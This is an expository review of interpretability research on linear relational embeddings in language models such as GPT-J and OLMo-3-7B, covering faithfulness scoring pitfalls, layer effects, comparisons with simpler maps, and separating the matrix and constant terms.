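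The largest error involved numbers. Rohweder and colleagues at first measured a faithfulness of 1.000 for presidents' birth years and election years. OLMo-3-7B's tokeniser splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the first token of every answer was a space, and the map and the model always agreed on it. When the researchers moved the space to the end of the prompt, so that the next token had to contain digits, faithfulness fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years.

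Even the corrected scores are based only on the first token of each answer. If that token is "174", 1743 and 1745 count as the same answer, so a match confirms the decade but not the year. LLaMA-13B's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so the first token of every birth year in the dataset is "1". Hernandez and colleagues therefore left both year relations out of their LLaMA results.

Two faulty scores can distort a comparison across relations. Rohweder and colleagues tested whether another measurement predicts faithfulness and found a rank correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations. The correlation would have been 0.42 if they had not corrected the two faulty scores.

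Spelling causes smaller errors when the true name is the target. In a separate test on 22 countries, Rohweder and colleagues checked whether the first token of a map's output matched the first token of the correct city. The model writes São Paulo as "Sao", which has a different first token, so this correct answer counted as a miss. "Delhi" also counted as a miss because the expected answer was "New Delhi". But any output of "N" counted as correct for Palau, because the first token of its capital, Ngerulmud, is the single letter "N". The errors roughly cancelled out in this test. The São Paulo error would not arise under the 2023 definition, which would use the model's own answer, "Sao", as the token to match.

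The obvious remedy is to score complete answers, and Rohweder and colleagues recommend it for relations whose objects unavoidably begin alike. It is harder than it sounds, because an LRE outputs one vector and that vector may hold little about the tokens after the first. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing vectors. They average the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer and fit a map to this average. Their score is

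cos(predicted object, true object) − cos(subject, true object)

averaged over unseen subjects. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the score measures how much closer the map brings the subject to the object in direction. Two universities now have different targets. Across the 28 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with first-token faithfulness, depending on the model. It has its own blind spot, however. If the objects of a relation all point in broadly similar directions, a map that always returned their average could raise the cosine without distinguishing one object from another.

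### Names that call up someone else

Scoring "occupation" this way involves assuming that the hidden state at the end of a name represents the person listed in the dataset. Rohweder and colleagues found signs that it sometimes doesn't. They used a readout that ranks the tokens a model associates with a name in the neutral prompt "… is known for". For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top token was "whistlebl". The researchers trace this to Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the readout produced "machining" and "manufacturing", apparently because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

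These are a few striking cases, not a count, and the readout is an approximation. But if the researchers are right about the cause, such names make faithfulness hard to interpret. If the map and the model disagree about Thommessen's occupation, the relation may still be linear for people the model recognises, and if they agree, both may be producing a default answer for an unfamiliar name. Scoring only correct answers removes some of these cases, though a default such as "actor" will sometimes be correct.

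Editing the dataset would not fully solve this, because two models can associate the same name with different people. Rohweder and colleagues instead propose checking which entity each model associates with each subject, and separating errors in identifying the subject from errors in decoding the relation. They have not tested this proposal.

### Choosing settings on the subjects that count

Rohweder and colleagues picked the best of 36 settings using the same subjects they scored, which can raise the score by luck alone. If all 36 settings had a true faithfulness of 0.5 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.7 on 24 subjects and about 0.53 on 994. Real settings are tested on the same subjects, so their errors tend to be correlated and luck raises the score less, but the effect is still largest for relations with the fewest subjects.

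Rohweder and colleagues also scored the eight subjects whose answers appear in the prompt and the eight whose Jacobians were used to build the map. For capital cities, that is 16 of the 24 countries. The reported faithfulness of 87.5 per cent corresponds to 21 of 24, and at most eight of those 21 countries were used in neither the prompt nor the map.

Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer for each relation by causality, the success rate of edits, so they tuned faithfulness only indirectly. This should inflate the faithfulness scores less than direct tuning would.

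Lu and colleagues used a stricter procedure. They read the subject halfway through the network for every relation, so they had no layer to tune, and they set aside a quarter of the pairs for scoring. This leaves few subjects to score in small relations. A quarter of 24 countries is six, and after removing those that the model gets wrong, a relation in their study could have as few as three subjects.

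## Which relations an affine map predicts and which it does not

In GPT-J, the LRE matches the model's answer for 98 per cent of adjectives when the relation is "comparative form", but for only 6 per cent of companies when the relation is "chief executive". Hernandez and colleagues report a faithfulness above 0.60 for 48 per cent of their relations. This matches their list of scores, which covers 46 of the 47 relations and has 22 above 0.60. Their summary describes these as relations where the map works for "a majority of the subjects", which slightly understates the result, since 31 of the 46 scores exceed 0.50.

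GPT-J dates from 2021, but in October 2026 Rohweder and colleagues published scores for a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, on 28 of the same relations. They chose relations whose subjects are named entities, such as people, countries and companies, which excluded all the linguistic and commonsense relations. The table shows a selection from both studies, along with the number of different answers each relation has in the dataset.

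| Relation | Different answers | GPT-J (2023) | OLMo-3-7B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | – |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 0.95 | – |
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Capital city of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Language of a country | 14 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Gender of a first name | 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Professional sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
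| University a person attended | 69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Instrument a person plays | 6 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Continent of a landmark | 5 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Country of a city | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Company that makes a product | 30 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Task done by a tool | 51 | 0.29 | – |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
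| Evolution of a Pokémon | 44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Father of a person | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Chief executive of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The GPT-J scores average 0.78 for linguistic relations, 0.64 for commonsense relations and 0.48 for factual ones. Only 7 of the 26 factual relations exceed 0.60. The bias relations average above 0.80, though several have only two possible answers.

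Similar relations can have quite different scores. GPT-J's maps give the capital for 88 per cent of countries and the currency for 58 per cent. They give an athlete's sport in 76 per cent of cases but the position in only 42 per cent. The relation between musicians and their instruments, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet, scores just below the 0.60 threshold, although the dataset contains only six instruments.

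Factual relations are also less linear in other kinds of models. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) examined GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, and two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Relations between forms of the same word were almost perfectly linear in all three. Errors were substantially higher for factual relations and for relations of meaning between words, especially where a word has several correct partners.

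In GPT-J, the affine map fails most clearly on the relation between companies and their chief executives, where its faithfulness is only 0.06. Faithfulness is measured only on companies whose chief executive GPT-J names correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain the low score. Hernandez and colleagues put the number of such companies at 69 in the text of their 2023 paper, but a table in the same paper gives an average of about 90 out of 298. Changing the layer or the examples did not help, and none of the four simpler methods they tried scored higher. These results are good evidence that GPT-J reaches the answers in some other way, but they do not prove that no affine map exists.

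### Agreement between models

Hernandez and colleagues also scored the relations in GPT-2-XL, an older and smaller model, and in LLaMA-13B. They compared the scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the relations fall in the same order in both models and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. A relation that is close to linear in one model is therefore usually close to linear in another, but there are many exceptions.

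Some of the disagreement may come from the test. It uses only the facts each model gets right, and these differ greatly between models. GPT-2-XL gets about 15 of the chief executives right and LLaMA-13B about 155. GPT-J and GPT-2-XL also share a tokeniser, so they have to predict the same first tokens, whereas LLaMA-13B's tokeniser splits many answers differently. This could be one reason GPT-J and GPT-2-XL agree best.

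The published scores for GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B have a rank correlation of about 0.78 over the 28 shared relations, which is within the range of the 2023 comparisons. Different researchers obtained the two sets of scores from models with different training data, so this is a fairly strong replication of the ordering. The two orderings agree most closely at the bottom, where the same three relations (chief executives, fathers and mothers) score lowest in both models.

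The level of the scores differs more. The average over the 28 relations is 0.52 for GPT-J and about 0.66 for OLMo-3-7B, and six relations rose by 0.30 or more. Rohweder and colleagues tuned their settings more closely to faithfulness, which should raise scores even on the same model, so the increase isn't clear evidence that newer models store more facts in linear form. Running their procedure on GPT-J would show how much of the increase comes from the tuning.

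A few relations scored lower in OLMo-3-7B. The score for the gender of a first name fell from 0.80 to 0.53 (10 of 19 names), which is about chance. The choice of layers may be responsible. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues read this relation from the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for a token before the first layer, while the earliest layer that Rohweder and colleagues tried was layer 5.

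The drop for currencies, from 0.58 to 0.40, is harder to explain this way. In a further check, the OLMo-3-7B map gave the right currency for only 1 of 10 countries with a slope factor of 3, and for none with a factor of 5 or 10.

Average accuracy seems to depend little on model size. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports results for linear maps trained to predict the answer's token directly from the subject representation. At the best layer, these maps ranked the correct token first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases in three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Always guessing the most common answer would have been correct in 14 to 18 per cent of cases.

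### Four simpler maps

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four alternatives on GPT-J, and the LRE had the highest average faithfulness in all four groups of relations.

The simplest alternative, called the logit lens, passes s straight to the decoder head. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It is equivalent to an LRE with an identity matrix and a zero constant, and it can work only if the hidden state at "Davis" already contains "trumpet" in the form that the decoder head uses for output. It performed poorly. This is not surprising, because the model uses the state at "Davis" to predict the next word, which might be "was" or "played". The state can contain the fact about the trumpet without making "trumpet" the most likely next word.

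The second alternative adds a fixed offset to s, as in word-vector arithmetic. The offset is the average difference between o and s over eight examples. This method's faithfulness was also well below the LRE's, so the matrix must contribute something beyond moving every subject by the same amount. Hernandez and colleagues conclude from these two comparisons that the matrix and the constant are both necessary. The evidence is stronger for the matrix than for the constant, because neither comparison keeps the matrix and removes the constant.

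The third alternative is linear regression on eight pairs of subject and object representations. Eight pairs are too few to determine the matrix, so the usual solution is the smallest matrix that fits them. The output for any new subject is a weighted mixture of the eight example objects. This might be adequate for professional sports, because eight athletes can cover most of the five sports in the dataset. It is nearly hopeless for capital cities, because a mixture of eight capitals is unlikely to produce the capital of a ninth country.

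The Jacobian does not have this restriction because it also covers directions in which the eight examples do not differ. The comparison therefore shows how much the derivatives add when examples are scarce. It doesn't show that regression is a poor method in general. The regression maps of Lu and colleagues, which used more examples, had average scores similar to those of the 2023 LREs.

In the fourth alternative, Hernandez and colleagues estimated an LRE as usual but applied it to the embedding of the subject's last token. For Miles Davis, this vector represents the word "Davis" and contains nothing about "Miles". The low scores show that the LRE depends on facts that the early layers add during enrichment, and does not work by associating particular words with particular answers.

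There are exceptions to this. Hernandez and colleagues selected the embedding layer for two relations, the gender of a first name and the year of a president's election, and layer 1 for the language of a country. A first name is often a single token, and the model may not need to look up anything else to associate it with a gender.

Some of the LRE's lead in these comparisons may come from tuning, because it has a tuned slope factor and the offset and the regression have no equivalent.

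### Why depth matters

Faithfulness depends heavily on the layer at which one reads s. For professional sports in GPT-J, it is high from about layer 7 to layer 17 of 28, then drops sharply. Faithfulness also rises and then falls for other relations, but for chief executives it stays low at every layer.

Enrichment is a natural explanation for the rise, because the map cannot extract a fact before the model has added it. To explain the fall, Hernandez and colleagues propose a "mode switch". In their account, a hidden state holds both information about the current word, such as its synonyms and attributes, and information for predicting the next word. In the later layers, predicting the next word takes priority, and the model "decisively" erases the information about the subject's attributes.

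They tested this hypothesis by removing the words that express the relation. The usual prompt consists of statements such as "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball" and ends with "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In the shortened version, the examples read "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis", and the prompt ends with "Lionel Messi". The object now comes right after the subject, so predicting the next word requires information about the sport, and the model should not erase that information if the hypothesis is right. Faithfulness did keep improving in the later layers with the shortened prompt.

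This result fits the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the structure of a transformer determines where both curves end. In the usual prompt, the state at "Messi" can affect the final position only through attention in later layers. After the last layer there is no attention left, so the Jacobian is exactly zero. The map is then just its constant term and gives the same answer for every athlete.

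In the shortened prompt, "Messi" is the final position, so s and o are the same vector after the last layer, and the map only has to reproduce it. The slope factor doesn't change the top token, because the decoder head normalises its input, so faithfulness must reach 1. The two curves would separate in this way even if the model never erased anything.

The drop after layer 17 may also occur because attention heads have already copied the sport from "Messi" to the final position. The later states at "Messi" could still contain the sport, but the model would no longer read it from there, so the Jacobian would show almost no effect.

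A probe can help distinguish these explanations because it reads a hidden state directly, regardless of what the rest of the model does with it. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* describes a probe that used the hidden state at the end of a sentence to predict how the model would answer a question about that sentence, such as what language or tense it was in, or whether it was true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe predicted answers about language and tense well from the early layers onwards, and it predicted answers about truth best in the middle layers.

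In the last layers of this model, the probe often matched the model's probabilities less closely, but it predicted the top answer almost as well as before. So at least some information about the earlier text remained in linear form near the end of the network. This counts against the strongest version of the mode switch, in which the model erases such information. The evidence isn't decisive, because it concerns properties of sentences in another model, not facts about named people in GPT-J. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, the match with the model's probabilities always worsened in the last layers.

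The best layer also depends on what one optimises. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues never selected a layer later than layer 11 for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. In OLMo-3-7B, layer 17, roughly halfway through the model, was best for 15 of the 28 relations, and the best layers for the other 13 were spread over the remaining five candidates. The GPT-J layers are probably earlier because Hernandez and colleagues selected them by how well edits worked, and edits stop working at an earlier layer than predictions do.

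### Sensitivity to wording and examples

As with capital cities, rephrasing the prompt changed the GPT-J scores very little for the other relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested. Faithfulness was between 0.78 and 0.81 for three prompts about an athlete's sport, between 0.41 and 0.46 for three prompts about a person's occupation, and 0.93 and 0.92 for two prompts about superlatives. For sports and occupations, these differences are smaller than the typical variation between random sets of examples.

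Larger wording changes had mixed effects in the study of sentences. When the researchers translated the question about a sentence's language, the probe's score on Llama-3.1-8B fell only for Italian, by 6.7 points. On Gemma-2-2B, the score was 12.5 points lower on average for Spanish and Italian than for English and Chinese. Changing the permitted answers about truth from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B but changed the Gemma-2-2B scores substantially, especially in the early layers. So the stability found with GPT-J does not extend to every model.

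The choice of examples can matter more than using eight instead of five. Across 24 random sets of eight, the standard deviation of faithfulness was 0.01 for comparatives, 0.16 for a person's native language and 0.20 for the years of presidential elections. The large spread for elections is unsurprising, because each trial scored only about ten presidents. But each native-language trial scored about 720 people, so chance in who was tested cannot explain much of that spread. Some sets of eight must produce better maps than others, or prompts that the map can match better.

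Rohweder and colleagues measured one part of this effect by keeping the subject term fixed and drawing 500 new sets of eight subjects for the constant. Across these draws, the map gave the right sport for 21 to 23 of 24 athletes and the right capital for 10 to 14 of 22 countries. In these relations, at least, the choice of subjects had only a modest effect.

### Do large answer sets cause the failures?

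Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the worst results tend to have names of people or companies as their answers. They suggest that there may be too many of these names for the model to encode reliably in linear form at a single layer. On the project's web page, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer LMs*, they introduce the same idea with "We think". They did not test this explanation.

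The lowest scores are for relations with hundreds of possible answers. The father, mother and chief executive relations score at most 0.14 in GPT-J and 0.07 in OLMo-3-7B. Among other relations, scores track the number of possible answers much less closely. GPT-J's map scores 0.31 on the makers of products, which have 30 possible answers, and 0.15 on Pokémon evolutions, which have 44, but 0.95 on past tenses, which have 76. Past tenses may be a special case, since the answer usually resembles the subject. But scores are also irregular among factual relations in OLMo-3-7B, with 0.80 for the countries of landmarks, which have 91 possible answers, and 0.40 for currencies, which have 23.

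Geometry does not impose a limit at this size either, because a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for an independent direction for each of the 968 fathers. A map does not even need one independent direction per answer, since Paccanaro and Hinton's method could arrange ten digits around a circle in two dimensions. If large answer sets are a problem, the reason must be what the model learned to store in s, where each fact shares limited space with many others.

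The number of answers in the dataset is also a poor measure of how many the model has to distinguish. The dataset lists 24 capitals, but the world has about 200, and the map has to pick the right token from the whole vocabulary. If all the world's capitals are counted, the capital-city relation has about as many possible answers as the company-headquarters relation has in the dataset. Yet GPT-J's map scores 0.88 on capital cities and 0.21 on company headquarters.

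A single map may also fail on a relation because the relation combines several simpler ones. Lu and colleagues compared the subjects that a single map fits best with those it fits worst, and found especially large gaps for company headquarters, products, mothers and fathers. The products relation is a mixture, but separating it this way made little difference: fitting one map for car makers and another for software and technology companies raised their cosine-based score by an average of only 0.018 for the first group and 0.009 for the second.

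A test by Rohweder and colleagues points to differences between individual subjects instead. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B names both cities correctly. Nine were in the original dataset, and the researchers added 13 that appear less often in text. With one fixed layer and slope factor, the map gave the right capital for 7 of the original nine but only 5 of the 13 additions. Its mistakes on the added countries included repeating the country's name, as with Kazakhstan, and giving a famous city associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco.

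The relation and its set of possible answers are the same for both groups, so the size of the answer set cannot explain the difference. The samples are small, but the result fits the researchers' suggestion that linear structure is weaker for entities that appeared less often in the training data. It also means that the score of 0.88 for capital cities, which both studies obtained from the same 24 countries, is probably too high for countries in general.

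## What the matrix and the constant term each contribute

The slope factor β sets the balance between the two parts of an LRE, the matrix W and the constant b. At β = 0, only the constant is left, so every subject gets the same answer. The decoder head normalises its input, so βWs + b has the same top token as Ws + b/β. The constant therefore matters less as β grows, and for a very large β the map behaves like the matrix alone.

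When β = 0, only the constant term remains, and Hernandez and colleagues measured a mean faithfulness of only 0.17 in GPT-J, compared with 0.59 at the β they chose. The constant alone therefore approximates the relation poorly. The largest β they tried, 5, is too low to show how well the matrix would do alone. Two later studies separated the parts. One removed the constant, and the other combined one relation's constant with another's matrix.

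### Why a Taylor expansion does not justify dropping the constant

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested the map Ws, where W is the average Jacobian as before. This is closer to Paccanaro and Hinton's original method, which also used a matrix with no constant term.

The Taylor approximation requires only that F is differentiable. Its constant, F(s₀) − Js₀, is zero only if Js₀ = F(s₀), a much stronger condition. A function meets this condition if doubling the input always doubles the output, but layer normalisation largely removes changes in the input's scale. In *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models* (2025), Xia and Kalita therefore distinguish relations that are "linearly approximable" from those that are "truly linear", and treat the second as something to test.

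The simplified normalisation used earlier, which divides a vector by its length, shows why the approximation needs the constant term. At s₀ = (1, 0) the normalisation returns (1, 0), but its Jacobian J there has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so Js₀ = (0, 0). The constant term therefore supplies the whole output, and without it the approximation would return (0, 0) at the one point where it should be exact.

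Averaging over several subjects can fix this. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the reference subjects, W halves every vector and b is (0.5, 0.5). For a new subject at (0.6, 0.8), the true output is also (0.6, 0.8). The matrix alone gives (0.3, 0.4), which points in the right direction, and the decoder head ignores the difference in length. Adding the constant gives (0.8, 0.9), which points in a slightly wrong direction.

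In other cases the constant term b is necessary. Suppose a prompt about colors makes the model add the same vector to its output for every subject, raising the scores of all color words. The derivative of a fixed vector is zero, so this vector doesn't affect W and must be included in b.

### Word forms and other relations

Xia and Kalita used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of word pairs published in 2016 for studying word vectors. It has 40 categories with 50 pairs each. Some categories cover changes in word form (morphology), such as "child" and "children" or "happy" and "happiness". The others cover word meanings, such as synonyms, or facts, such as the nationality of a famous person. Xia and Kalita wrote a prompt for each category, such as "To fulfill results in a" for the pair "fulfill" and "fulfillment". They left out two categories, comparatives and one kind of antonym,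 because of preprocessing problems.

As in the 2023 study, W and b were estimated from eight examples, and the maps were scored on other pairs that the model completes correctly. The table gives faithfulness as a percentage.

| Model and relations | Matrix alone | Matrix and constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 14 morphological relations | 90 | 95 |
| GPT-J, other relations | 40 | 61 |
| Llama-7b, plurals in four languages | 56 | 68 |
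| Llama-7b, colors of things | 19 | 70 |

In GPT-J, removing the constant lowers the score by 5 points on morphology and 21 points on the other relations. Each score is for the best of several layers, averaged over four runs, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. The full map also had a tuned slope factor. The matrix alone has no comparable factor to tune, because multiplying its output by a number doesn't change the top token. The 5-point gap may therefore overstate how much the constant contributes on morphology.

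They chose a slope factor of β = 7, much higher than the 2.25 that Hernandez and colleagues used for GPT-J. This gives the constant a seventh of the weight it would have at β = 1. It still adds 21 points on the other relations, which suggests that a small push towards the right kind of answer can be enough to change the top token.

Some morphological relations did benefit from the constant, including those that add a prefix. This makes sense because the correct answers for a prefix share a few first tokens. The 50 words in the "un-" category have only 7 different first tokens, and those in the "over-" category have 4, compared with 47 for plurals. A constant that favors the token "un" would match the first token of most "un-" answers regardless of the adjective. Without a constant, the map has to produce "un" from each adjective's representation.

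The English results were similar in Llama-7b. This was a useful check because Llama-7b runs attention and the multi-layer perceptron one after the other within each layer, while GPT-J, unusually, runs them in parallel. For other languages, Xia and Kalita wrote prompts for one morphological relation, plurals, and one non-morphological relation, the colors of things. The plural scores in the table are for German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese.

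Xia and Kalita describe the two maps' results on plurals as similar. The 12-point gap is larger than that suggests, but it is much smaller than the 51-point gap for colors. The multilingual test includes only one relation of each kind, so it supports the contrast between plurals and colors better than a general rule about morphology.

### Does the matrix produce the new form?

Shared first tokens, which Christ and colleagues suspected in superlatives, could also inflate these scores, because a map that only returns "righteous" may count as matching "righteousness".

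Xia and Kalita checked this for three relations by counting how often the top token from the matrix alone was the full derived word, only a stem, or something else.

| Relation | Full word | Stem | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural of a noun | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in "-tion" | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective to noun in "-ness" | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The plural results are convincing because all 42 outputs were full plural forms, and the published examples include "children" for "child" and "women" for "woman", which the map could not get by copying the singular. For nouns in "-tion", the full word was also the most common output. For nouns in "-ness", however, stems outnumber full words by five to one, so a high faithfulness score for that relation is weak evidence that the matrix adds "-ness". This ratio also conflicts with Xia and Kalita's view that the counts show a consistent preference for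 correct forms over stems.

The same problem could affect plurals in other languages. Hungarian, for example, forms plurals with a suffix, so a plural may share its first token with the singular, especially if the tokeniser splits Hungarian words into short pieces.

### What the constant adds

To test the constant, Xia and Kalita also replaced W with the identity matrix but kept b, which gives the map s + b. Unlike b alone, this map can give different answers for different subjects, because it keeps s. Neither this map nor a fixed offset could reproduce morphology, but both did better on facts and word meanings. For the colors of things in Llama-7b, s + b scored 45 per cent, compared with 19 for the matrix alone and 70 for the full map.

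These color scores fit the idea that b favors color words in general while s favors words associated with the particular thing. Since there are few colors to choose from, part of the 45 per cent could also come from naming a common color too often. Xia and Kalita conclude that the matrix provides alternative forms of a word and the constant "conceptual shifts".

They also make a geometric argument. They projected the vectors for pairs of animals and their young onto a plane and found that W gave the cloud of subjects a shape similar to that of the true outputs, while b accounted for most of the shift toward the outputs' position. However, one axis of the plane was the direction of b, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. Adding b can only move points along the first axis, so this projection tends to make b's contribution look large.

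These tests show that the matrix alone can predict the model's word forms. None of them involved edits, so they don't show whether the matrix can also be used to change those forms.

### Combining the parts of two relations

If the constant carries the relation and the matrix reads out the subject, it should be possible to borrow the matrix from a different relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this in OLMo-3-7B in October 2026. They kept the constant for "capital city" and replaced the subject term, βWs, with the one for "largest city":

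output = b(capital) + βW(largest city)s

The subject s is the same country in both terms. Only the prompt used to estimate the matrix differs.

The test uses the 22 countries introduced earlier, whose capital is not their largest city. For Australia, the output counts as correct only if it is Canberra, not Sydney, so a correct answer shows which relation the output follows. Rohweder and colleagues left out countries where either city was disputed. They also left out countries where the model got one of the two cities wrong, and in all of those it had named the same city for both.

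They did the same with the sports and positions of 24 athletes. They built each subject's map using the other test subjects as references, took the subject representation after layer 17, and set β to 3.

The table shows how many answers were correct with each subject term. The "neutral prompt" column uses a term estimated from "… is known for", which mentions no particular relation.

| Constant | Subjects | Own term | Paired relation's term | Neutral prompt | Currency prompt | Another subject's term | No subject term |
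|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | – | 6 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | – | 3 | 6 |

The capital-city map gets 12 capitals right with either its own term or the largest-city term, and 11 of them are the same in both cases. The reverse swap lowers the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. For athletes, swapping the terms for position and sport makes little difference, giving 21 correct positions instead of 19 and 21 correct sports instead of 22.

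The constant term alone gives no correct capitals or largest cities. This is almost inevitable, because the constant hardly changes from one country to the next and the 22 capitals are all different. For athletes, the constant can be right more often by producing a common answer, and it gets 7 positions and 6 sports right.

As a control, Rohweder and colleagues added another subject's term, taken from the neutral prompt. This gave no correct cities, 6 correct positions and 3 correct sports, no better than the constant alone. The correct answers in the main test therefore depend on adding a vector from the right subject, not just any vector of a suitable size.

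The position result has at least two possible explanations. The subject term, estimated from a question about sport, may still carry information about the athlete's position. It may instead carry only the sport, which would also help because the constant term could then favor a typical position for that sport. The whole dataset has 14 positions, so knowing the sport narrows the choice considerably.

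### How much depends on the reference subjects

In the main test, the reference subjects barely changed from one country or athlete to the next. Rohweder and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the 500 random reference sets mentioned earlier, changing only the constant. The table gives the average number of correct answers, with the range in brackets.

| Constant | Own term | Paired relation's term |
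|---|---|---|
| Capital city (22 subjects) | 10.7 (10–14) | 9.7 (9–11) |
| Largest city (22 subjects) | 11.3 (10–12) | 9.3 (8–10) |
| Position (24 subjects) | 18.3 (17–20) | 17.3 (15–21) |
| Sport (24 subjects) | 22.0 (21–23) | 20.4 (16–23) |

In every relation, borrowing a subject term reduces the number of correct answers by one or two on average, so the tie at 12 capitals and the gain on positions were slightly lucky. The main result holds because the borrowed terms still preserve most of the correct answers, but the two terms are not fully interchangeable.

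As well as information about the relation, the constant carries some information about typical answers for the subjects used to estimate it. Constants estimated with more soccer players among the subjects gave fewer correct positions, with a rank correlation of −0.32. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that such a constant leans towards soccer positions.

### Does the constant carry the relation?

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the constant captures the relation, while the subject term supplies what the model associates with the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a similar division in *Summing Up The Facts*, a study of individual attention heads. They measured how much each head in Pythia-2.8b directly raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. They also distinguished between what a head reads from the subject's tokens and what it reads from the words that express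 the relation.

Some attention heads, called relation heads, raise the scores of many answers of the right kind. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", these include Italy and Spain. Subject heads raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Both kinds of head raise Italy's score, and the model adds their contributions together.

This could explain the recombination results. A relation head's contribution hardly depends on the subject, so it has almost no effect on the Jacobian and ends up in the constant. A subject head copies information from the subject, so its contribution appears in the matrix. Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads extract much the same information whatever the question. For example, one subject head still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". If OLMo-3-7B has similar heads, two relations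 with the same subjects should have partly interchangeable matrices.

The division isn't strict in either study. Pythia-2.8b also has mixed heads, which read from both the subject and the relation, and the relation can affect how strongly a subject head attends to the subject. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, and OLMo-3-7B is more than twice the size of Pythia-2.8b.

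The currency prompt shows most clearly that the matrix also carries part of the relation. Rohweder and colleagues estimated a subject term from "The official currency of … is the" and added it to each of the two city constants. This produced 6 correct capitals and 5 correct largest cities, far more than the constant alone, so even a prompt about currency brings out some information about a country's cities. But each relation's own subject term produced about twice as many correct answers. The choice of prompt would not matter this much if the matrix only read out the subject in a general way.

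Morphology is an even clearer exception. When Xia and Kalita removed the constant, the map for plurals still gave "children" for "child", so the matrix must contain what is specific to plurals. The constant may matter most when a relation selects among things the model already associates with a subject, such as a country's cities, and least when the relation changes the subject's form. Swapping the plural and past-tense matrices for words that are both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", would test this directly.

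The evidence for the general claim is also narrow, coming from two pairs of relations in one model, with 22 countries and 24 athletes. The choice of β = 3 was not independent of the test, because Rohweder and colleagues made it after looking at an earlier version of the experiment. That version used the same 24 athletes, and 7 of its 12 countries are among the final 22. They did not adjust β again.

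The method also works only on relations that an LRE already fits fairly well. Rohweder and colleagues consider "mother" and "father" the strongest possible test, because the two relations share 748 subjects in the dataset and both have people's names as answers. A constant that merely favored the right kind of answer would not distinguish between them. But the LRE for each has a faithfulness of only 0.07, so a borrowed term has almost no correct answers to preserve.

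## Testing for linear relations without the Jacobian

A faithfulness of 0.07 for the relation "mother" could mean either that no affine map can read a person's mother from the model's representation of that person, or that such a map exists but the Jacobian estimate misses it. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) favour the first explanation for the relations on which their maps fail, writing in their abstract that this knowledge "is not linearly encoded". Checking this requires a definition of a linear relation that does not involve the Jacobian, and a test based on it.

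### A definition based on the model's predictions

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, supply the definition. Let h(t) be the last-layer hidden state at the end of a text t, such as "Miles Davis", after the model's final normalisation. Let h(t + q) be the state at the end of the same text followed by a query q, such as "plays the". The relation is linear if there is one matrix A and one constant vector a such that, for every text t,

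h(t + q) = A h(t) + a

The two sides have to agree only in the directions that affect the scores of the relevant answers, here the names of instruments.

We can turn this into a statement about probabilities. The decoder head has a vector u_y for each token y, and the token's score is the dot product of u_y with the hidden state. If the equation above holds, the score of y after the text and the query is

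h(t + q) · u_y = h(t) · (Aᵀu_y) + a · u_y

The right-hand side contains only the state for the text alone, multiplied by one fixed vector per answer, plus one fixed number per answer. So a linear classifier that never receives the query can reproduce the model's probabilities for the query's answers. Marconato and colleagues call this property linear probing.

Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the number of permitted answers limits how many directions the map must be correct in. With two answers, "yes" and "no", it must be correct in one direction out of thousands, and with 20 answers, in at most 19.

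Some queries satisfy the definition trivially. If the query is an instruction to reply "42" whatever came before, and the model follows it, then A can be zero and the constant alone gives the output. Any test based on the definition has to rule out such cases.

The definition takes both states from the last layer, whereas an LRE usually reads the subject from an earlier one.

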